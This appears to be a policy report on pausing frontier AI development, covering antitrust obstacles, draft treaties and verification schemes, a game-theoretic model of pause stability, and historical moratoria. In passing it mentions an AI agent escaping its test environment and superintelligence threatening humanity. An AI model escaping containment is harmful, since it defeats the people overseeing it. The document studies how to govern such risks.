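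The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in an antitrust case that looks similar. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, and argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the court ruled that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable. AI companies could argue that their case is different because a runaway system would harm the whole world, not just customers who chose a cheap supplier. They may have a better chance of getting the law changed with that argument than of winning under the present law.

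Holland & Knight suggests that rivals would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own development schedule. That is probably true, but it leaves out an agreement on schedules, the only part that would solve the free-rider problem. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to companies that do research together, but it is much less useful to companies that want to agree to stop development.

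In September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business publicly backed it. Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic and the other three companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the essay and the public support for it amounted to an illegal agreement that will make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. To win, they will have to prove that an agreement existed, and public statements of support for an essay may not be enough. But plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, so even a weak claim gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against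 the next meeting with its competitors.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate between the companies or to issue "a narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, the Los Angeles Times reported. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had already tried to put a narrow exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill.

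Antitrust officials from both parties have been sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from newcomers. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these remarks and reports that Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

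Most of the antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to publish guidance. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where the department and the Federal Trade Commission announced in 2014 that sharing technical information about threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Similar guidance could let AI companies warn each other about a jailbreak or an agent that had escaped its test environment. It might not cover an agreement about when to train or release a model. One contributor also doubted that the agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, since they lack the expertise.

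Kanter's reassurance therefore mostly doesn't address the companies' request. He is probably right that they can share safety research without an exemption, but a company that promised its rivals not to do any training runs for six months would be taking a serious legal risk.

The companies can avoid that risk by asking the government to impose the halt. Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has held that competitors may lobby together, even for a law that restricts competition between them. The subscribers' lawsuit cites the open letter that AI employees published in July as an early sign of collusion, but that part of the case looks weak because the letter was addressed to the government. If Congress did order a moratorium, the companies would be obeying a law and would not need a private agreement, which they probably could not make under current law.

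## Can rival states keep a joint pause?

If Congress ordered a halt, American companies would have to obey and Chinese companies would not. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

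People and companies can also leave for countries outside the pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, guesses that algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped work. If that is right, a country outside the pause could gain a lot by hiring a few dozen of them. In a separate post on countries that refuse to join, MIRI says AI companies there could undercut companies bound by the rules, which would then lobby their own governments to stay out. Chips are harder to move than people, but a company can rent them abroad, as Chinese developers have done.

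### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is the most detailed attempt to deal with these problems. It would put the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and a technical body would handle daily work. In an emergency, the head of that body could immediately lower the compute limits or widen the research ban for up to 30 days. Other countries could sign the treaty but would have no vote at first, though the council could add members later.

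Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared, inspected facility. Companies would still own their chips, though the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely. Members would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, since Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries might have to build more data centre space first.

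Training runs between 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, who would both have to be in the building. Each country's inspector could therefore block a medium-sized training run in the other country.

If a member suspected a hidden project, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. Read literally, this rule lets each country veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. A veto would look like an admission of guilt,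 and both countries would still have their own spies and satellites, but allowing one is strange in a treaty meant to reassure two governments that distrust each other.

The ban on helping with forbidden research would apply abroad as well as at home. For instance, it would cover a company in one country that hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. MIRI wants researchers to know that they risk arrest if they emigrate to continue banned work. It also proposes that the coalition pay for jobs in safer research, which would make these researchers more expensive to poach.

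Countries that refused to sign the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could use supervised computing clusters, and poorer members would get help with the costs. If any country, member or not, seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, if those failed, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate against such measures if they were necessary and proportionate, but countries outside the treaty would have made no such promise.

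A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Neither superpower seems likely to do that. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, noting that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as giving each superpower a switch that can permanently disable the other's clusters.

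Plan A, a proposal from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, adopts some of these options. It is meant to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other would check that it did. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with the plan's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how the two sides could make the deal reversible. The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, if the host countries accepted the risk of attack. Each side could then destroy the other's new chips without attacking its homeland if the deal collapsed.

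### How long a pause could hold

Each country can safely pause only if it can react in time when the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how much time countries have to react and how that changes during a pause.

The model starts with a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas:

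follower's monthly progress = *a* + *δ* × *G*

Here *a* is the follower's own research, *G* is the gap between the two countries and *δ* is the share of the gap that borrowing closes each month. If the leader stops, *G* shrinks and there is less left to borrow, so the last stretch is slow. With *a* held constant, the time to catch up is

*T* = (1 ÷ *δ*) × ln(1 + *δG* ÷ *a*)

where *G* is the gap on the day the leader stops. In Gan's main example the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month lead. This is an assumption and not a finding. Gan took both numbers from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to the amount of borrowing they imply, which is 81% of the follower's initial progress.

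If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so it doubles every year. The later the follower starts a secret programme, the faster it catches up. If it started after 24 months of pause, it would need only 5.74 months.

Whether anyone would cheat depends on what each outcome is worth. Gan gives a country 1 point for surviving and 4 for controlling the strategic future, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks away. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The results are:

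- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
- If one advances secretly and the other does not respond, the cheat gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
- If both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

A country that waits while the other advances gets 0.6, so on discovering a secret programme it would do better to restart its own. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If *p* is the chance of detection in time, cheating does not pay when

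3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p* ≤ 2.5, which means *p* ≥ 32%

The same kind of condition applies to a company weighing a fine, except that here a late discovery is worthless. If inspectors find a secret programme at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A 32% chance requires *m* × *w* to be about 0.383, so a country with half as much time to respond needs twice as much monitoring.

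Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m* in the example. Neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference between pausing together and racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. The shortest window that still supports a pause is therefore

0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of pausing, after monitoring costs | Value of racing |
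|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | 1.0 |

The window falls to the required 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth, even though nobody has cheated and the gap has not changed. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would hold until month 31.8, close to the end of the example's three-year pause, though Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause could never begin, because the required window would be 13.8 months and only 12 are available on the first day.

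### Which assumptions matter

These dates cannot predict how long a real pause would last. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost is just as arbitrary. Halving or doubling that cost moves the answer from "nearly three years" to "never". The direction of the effect is more believable. If both countries keep adding chips and nothing else changes, each has less and less time to respond to cheating.

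One possible remedy is to stop adding chips. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, Gan's pause would end at month 10.9. If it did not grow at all, the follower would still need 12 months at the end of the pause. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let the council cap annual chip production, a power that looks more important given Gan's result than it does in the treaty. Even with a cap, better algorithms could still shorten the window.

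The pause is also more fragile if the follower does more of its own research. Gan's standard follower, at the same level of capability, does research at about 13% of the leader's speed. China may be faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese owners hold 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 8% of what the five largest American owners hold, and the square root of 8% is about 28%. In Gan's closest case, 27%, the pause holds only until month 8. The comparison is rough because it leaves out smuggled and rented chips and assumes that both countries devote the same share of their computing power to research.

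Gan may also understate how stable the pause is by assuming that a paused leader is defeated once the follower overtakes it. In the simulation, a leader that restarts on schedule after 36 months still reaches the most advanced stage first, at month 39.6. A follower that cared only about finishing first would gain little by cheating.

A 32% chance of detection is also a low standard. It makes cheating a losing choice on average, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for in the example.

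In Gan's model, the threat to restart may not deter cheating if a race would probably end in disaster. The example uses a 40% risk of disaster, but Gan's own simulation gives 80% for an all-out race. At 80%, a leader that discovered cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join in, so its threat to restart would not be believable. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race more survivable, and the pause then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. MIRI's proposal partly avoids this problem because it relies on a threat to destroy the cheat's data centres instead of a threat to join the race.

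Gan finds that the pause would be safer, and so more worth keeping, if the treaty committed the follower to as much safety research as the leader. In the main example, the pause would then last until month 25.5. But inspectors would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is difficult even without a rival government trying to mislead them.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

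Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, but governments also worry about what inspectors will learn. An inspector who can confirm that a laboratory is not training a forbidden model can probably also see how it trains its permitted ones. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China accept the loss of secrecy and place inspectors inside each other's leading laboratories. The inspectors could question staff and read code, internal messages and records of what the chips were doing, but could not change anything. This needs almost no new technology, because companies already keep most of these records. It would also let governments enforce rules that cannot be written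 as compute limits, such as how long AI agents may work without supervision.

Choussat and Khoja answer the worry about trade secrets by arguing that AI companies leak them anyway. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and a determined government can hack a company or bribe its staff. That is probably right about many individual ideas, but stealing some of a company's secrets is slower and riskier than reading all of them with permission. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower borrows ideas lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Free access to the leader's code would presumably shorten it. So inspectors in laboratories would make detection more likely but leave less time to act on it, and Gan does not estimate which effect would be larger.

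The inspectors would also see only the laboratories they knew about. To find others, Choussat and Khoja rely on chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data, which reveal large sites much more reliably than small ones.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) prefer to protect the secrets. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, they describe six layers of checks, each intended to catch a violation even if the others fail.

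| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip's own record of its work | Neither side may trust the other's chip suppliers |
| Taps on network cables | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the activity | Technical problems remain unsolved |
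| Whistleblowers | Reports from people involved | They may be few, or loyal to the project |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, spies' reports | Other countries cannot easily check it |

The last three layers could start soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the first three until researchers have made substantial progress. A treaty signed today would therefore depend mostly on people. These layers are not fully independent, because a government that can frighten the staff of a secret project weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. The scheme is also designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it might miss smaller ones.

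Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, reach a similar view of the timing. They judge that countries could not verify rules about computing in data centres today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming, for instance, that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Their proposal would work roughly like this:

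1. Trusted hardware in a country's data centre turns its code and data into short strings called cryptographic commitments. A commitment does not reveal the data, but it lets the country prove later that it has not changed anything.
2. The two rivals jointly build and guard a neutral data centre whose contents neither can read.
3. The country sends its encrypted code and data there, and the computers confirm that they match the commitments.
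4. The rival runs its own secret tests on the material and learns only the results.

The trusted hardware could be part of the AI chips or the network that connects them. Harack and colleagues think adding new features to chips would take years, and neither side could fully check an advanced chip without destroying it. Network devices can use older manufacturing methods that both countries could inspect, and engineers might produce them in months. Nobody has shown that the network version works at scale.

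Harack and colleagues doubt that inspectors and informants are reliable enough to support a treaty by themselves. Choussat and Khoja think inspectors could be enough for many years, during which the two countries could develop better technology. The two proposals fit together fairly well, with inspectors at the start and hardware later, if both governments can accept losing secrets in the meantime. Money is probably a smaller obstacle. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, the initial verification hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and each new data centre would cost between 0.1% and 1% more.

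### Countries outside and cheats inside

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a treaty would fail because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Five countries were recognised nuclear powers when that treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired the bomb since (though Israel probably had one already). The column argues that American military protection did more than the treaty to persuade allies not to build weapons. It also argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools while other countries kept attacking.

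The last point is only partly right about Scher and colleagues' draft, which would let countries keep the models they already have. But the nuclear comparison is even more damaging than the column suggests. MIRI says that, ideally, countries would comply at least as well as they have with the nuclear treaty. Yet Scher and colleagues believe that one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. Several countries have acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty and the world has survived, but by MIRI's reasoning it might not survive the first such failure with AI.

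Cheating by members may be a greater danger. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. GPT-6 Astra's training run used perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the usual 40% of maximum speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about four years to repeat a run of that size, and 500,000 would need a month. The treaty could therefore survive cheating at the low end of MIRI's range but would collapse at the high end. A country that merely suspected the larger number might decide to race as well.

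MIRI's best reply is that a country outside the coalition would find it far harder to make advanced AI chips than Pakistan and North Korea found it to enrich uranium or produce plutonium. The coalition would need only the United States, China and the few other countries that supply essential parts and machines, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Outside the coalition, countries' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, and they could not secretly train models on rented chips because the coalition would monitor its own data centres. For most governments, joining would be the easiest way to get modern chips.

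This is a good answer for almost every country except the United States and China. China already makes some AI chips, so a coalition could not simply cut it off, and most leading AI companies are American. If either country cheated, MIRI would fall back on what it calls "verification at gunpoint", in which the other members threaten to destroy the cheat's AI infrastructure unless it proves that it has stopped. Between two nuclear powers, the threat is believable only if the leaders making it are convinced that superintelligence would kill them too. MIRI accepts that leaders do not believe this today and expects them to agree to much more intrusive inspections if they come to believe it. Even then, better algorithms could eventually let a country with few chips catch up, though MIRI thinks this would take many years.

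### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. After an earlier summit in September, the United States had announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

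These are officials' descriptions of conversations, and they include no mention of a limit on training. Scher and colleagues outline three steps toward their treaty. The two heads of state first make a joint declaration, then the countries set up secure channels between officials and confidential reports on important AI systems, and after that they negotiate limits. The incident channel fits the second step, but the Shenzhen talks seem to have produced two separate accounts instead of a joint declaration.

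On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can't compel them. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

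## What happened when research or AI was halted before?

No group of states has yet tried to halt AI training together, so evidence on whether such a halt would hold has to come from other cases. American scientists and officials have paused risky biology research, many governments restrict the editing of human embryos, and the nuclear powers once stopped testing bombs for nearly three years. Two other halts restricted the use of AI but not research on it.

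### The pause scientists asked of themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a laboratory might create a bacterium that carried cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would make bacteria resist antibiotics or produce toxins when they did not do so naturally. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses. Most other genetic research could continue.

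Nobody inspected laboratories, and any group with the right skills could have carried on in private. As far as anyone knows, no group in the West did. Biologists make their careers by publishing, and a paper describing a forbidden experiment would have revealed that they had broken the moratorium. Most American biologists also relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which the letter had asked to write safety rules. The technique offered almost no profit yet.

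The scientists had also planned how the pause would end. In February 1975, seven months into the pause, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could restart under precautions that matched its risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories, or weakened bacteria that would die outside the lab. A few experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 NIH required the researchers it funded to take similar precautions, and it loosened these rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

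The best-known breach of those rules came once money was at stake. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing rivals to copy the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The team then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The public learned of the breach only months later, from a journalist.

The pause also restrained only scientists who wanted to publish. At about the same time, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Soviet scientists did recombinant DNA experiments during the pause, and nobody abroad could stop them.

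### Cutting off the money for risky virus research

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for such work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It also asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue.

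This halt was easy to enforce because NIH knew whom it was paying, but deciding which experiments the halt covered was harder. In 2016 NIH officials asked whether it covered a plan by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit working with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, to build hybrid bat coronaviruses. They decided that it did not, provided the work stopped if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In 2021 NIH said that one hybrid had made mice sicker than expected and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The officials had to predict the result of an experiment before anyone ran it, and a regulator faces the same problem if it must predict what an AI model will be able to do before anyone trains it.

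The pause ended in December 2017, after 38 months, when the health department adopted a process for reviewing the most dangerous projects before funding them. That process covered only a handful of projects, and after the Covid-19 pandemic many politicians thought it too weak. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, this time not limited to three kinds of virus. He also ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries where his government thought research was poorly supervised. By that summer NIH had suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for writing a replacement policy.

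An institution that broke the new rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. That is a serious threat to a university, but much less so to an AI company, whose money comes from investors and customers. Some biology research also gets no federal funding, and the order called for officials to propose ways of governing it.

### The gene-edited babies

Changes to the DNA of an embryo can pass to all its descendants. In December 2015 an international summit of scientists in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions, and neither document names anyone to judge whether they have been met.

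Many countries already had laws against pregnancies from edited embryos, and about 75 prohibited them by 2020. Since 2015, the US Congress has used its annual spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial. But many fertility clinics and laboratories had the equipment to try, and edited embryos look the same as unedited ones.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines had forbidden this since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty. The court that later convicted him found that his team had forged an ethics committee's approval. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans and did not alert the authorities. He Jiankui was caught largely because he wanted the credit. His team had entered the trial in a public register, where a journalist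 found it, and he had been preparing to announce the births himself.

The court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and a third edited child was born in 2019. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. No other group had announced the birth of an edited child by the end of 2025, so the limit has held fairly well, although a clinic that kept quiet could probably escape notice. Commercial interest is growing. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, announced it had raised about $30 million to study heritable editing. That year, three gene- and cell-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

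### The nuclear test moratorium

In the autumn of 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only countries with nuclear weapons, stopped testing them while they negotiated a treaty. Each government had announced that it would stop but had signed no agreement to do so. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November before stopping.

Large tests were hard to hide. An explosion in the atmosphere leaves radioactive dust that aircraft can collect far away, and seismometers can detect a large explosion underground. Small underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. In 1958, experts from both sides estimated that about 170 monitoring stations on land could identify explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. American scientists soon concluded that this estimate was optimistic.

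The United States also used the definition of a nuclear test to continue some experiments during the moratorium. Its Los Alamos laboratory secretly carried out 35 experiments that President Eisenhower's government had decided did not count as nuclear tests. Each released nuclear energy equivalent to less than a pound of TNT.

The halt in nuclear testing lasted almost 34 months. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the halt, exploded its first bomb two months later. On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest explosion ever made. Its scientists had evidently been preparing for months. The United States carried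 out an underground test within two weeks of the Soviet resumption, but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962.

The Soviet Union announced that it was breaking this moratorium, so better detection would not have preserved it. The Soviets faced no penalty except that their rivals would stop observing the moratorium too, and they had kept the ability to restart quickly. A pause in AI training would have the same weakness if both sides kept adding chips, as they do in Gan's model.

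The powers did better in 1963, when they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The countries that signed have largely kept to the treaty, though they went on to explode many hundreds of bombs underground.

### City bans on facial recognition

In June 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition, according to the San Francisco Controller's Office report *San Francisco Needs To Improve The Way It Oversees Its Procurement* (2021). The software compares a photograph of a face with a database of images, and critics feared mass surveillance and racial bias. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* reports that about 18 cities had banned police from using it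 by the end of 2020 and five more did in 2021, but none did in the next two years. Unlike moratoriums, these bans had no planned end.

A city could bind only its own employees. Other police forces kept the software, so an officer could ask a colleague elsewhere to run a search. Some departments considered this lawful. In The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021), a police spokesman in Easthampton, Massachusetts, said officers could use results from another law enforcement agency but not from a business. The police chief in nearby Northampton said officers there could use results from either. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that Northampton's law contained no such exception.

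San Francisco's police also asked neighbouring forces to run searches. They admitted getting round the ban six times and blamed two officers for most of the violations, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. The campaign group Secure Justice sued in 2024, claiming that the practice was more widespread. It alleged that the police had broken the ban many times in four years, according to KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024).

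The public had little chance of detecting a breach, because a search takes one email and leaves no trace outside police files. The city therefore depended heavily on the police to report their own conduct. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) sent the city's legislators a list of requests for facial recognition. But when the digital-rights group EFF asked for records about the technology and about the department's dealings with a regional intelligence centre, its response was so inadequate that the city's public records appeals body unanimously found the department had broken the law.

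Support for the bans also weakened. Crime rose and developers lobbied harder, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022), and Virginia decided to drop its ban on local police use a year after approving it. New Orleans overturned its ban in July 2022. The ACLU later accused police there of evading the city's remaining limits through Project NOLA, a private camera network. San Francisco's ban remains law, but voters expanded police surveillance powers in March 2024, and 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) argues that this made the ban ineffective.

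### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), which later heard the case, states that OpenAI had suffered a data breach ten days earlier. The authority also doubted that the company had a legal basis for training its models on personal data. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023), Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would "of course defer" to the Italian government, and the company itself withdrew ChatGPT from Italy.

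Within two weeks the authority published a list of what OpenAI had to do to return. According to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), the company had until 30 April to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, and ask users their age, and until the end of September to introduce a stronger age check. ANSA (2023) reported that OpenAI restored access on 28 April after sending the authority an account of its changes.

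The order bound OpenAI, but people in Italy could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, measured both this evasion and the effect of the block on programmers. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared four working days before the block with four working days after it:

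effect of the block = change in Italy − change in the other three countries

Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the effect of anything that affected all four countries, such as the approach of Easter. The block had no significant effect on overall output. The share of users producing code on a given day rose by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, from an average of about 23%, but the margin of error included a fall of nearly a point. The exception was a drop in the number of users who closed issues (reported bugs and other outstanding tasks), but it was barely distinguishable from chance once Kreitmeir and Raschky allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

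Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code in 2023, or distracting them.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the study that the 2024 paper replaced, reported that output had fallen by around 50%. That figure was a two-day drop in new software releases among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of the same users' output showed no significant fall.

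The evidence of evasion is the same in both versions. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches for VPNs were 52.2 points higher on Google's 100-point scale of relative interest than the estimated level without the block. The average rise over the week was 20.6 points. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9.4%. A search does not prove that someone got through, and the study had no daily figures for VPN use. But the surge in searches faded within days, as one would expect if people had found a way in.

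Programmers also had legal substitutes, such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology and kept working throughout. So the study cannot show what would happen if a country lost all such tools, and four days is a short time in software development. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, and that beginners had gained the most from it, which is hard to reconcile with Kreitmeir and Raschky's result. The longer period makes their estimate a better guide to the losses from a lasting halt, but it also gives unrelated differences between the countries more time to affect the estimate.

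OpenAI complied quickly because it had a public service to lose and a short list of things to fix. The authority fined the company €15 million in November 2024, but the Tribunale di Roma annulled the fine in March 2026 because Ireland's regulator had become responsible once OpenAI had a recognised base there.

### Why some halts held

| Halt | Who could breach it | Control through funding | Visibility of a breach | Commercial value | Condition for resuming | Result |
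|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biology laboratories worldwide | Strong in the US | Low until publication | Low at first | Precautions agreed at a planned meeting | Held for 7 months in the West, but not in the Soviet Union |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Federally funded laboratories | Complete for federal grants | Moderate, through grant reports | Low | A new review process | Held for 38 months, with exemptions |
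| Heritable genome editing, 2015 onwards | Clinics and laboratories worldwide | Partial | Low until someone announces a birth | Low but rising | Safety and broad public agreement | One known breach, three children |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three governments, with France outside | None | High, except for small underground tests | Low, but high military value | None agreed | Collapsed after 34 months |
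| Police facial recognition, 2019 onwards | Individual officers, through outside agencies | City budgets only | Very low | Moderate | None | Breaches and several repeals |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | One company and its users | None | High for the company, low for users | High | A dated list of changes | Company complied for 4 weeks, some users probably did not |

The nuclear moratorium collapsed even though it had only three participants and nuclear tests were among the easiest breaches to see. The recombinant DNA pause held in the West, although laboratories all over the world were asked to take part.

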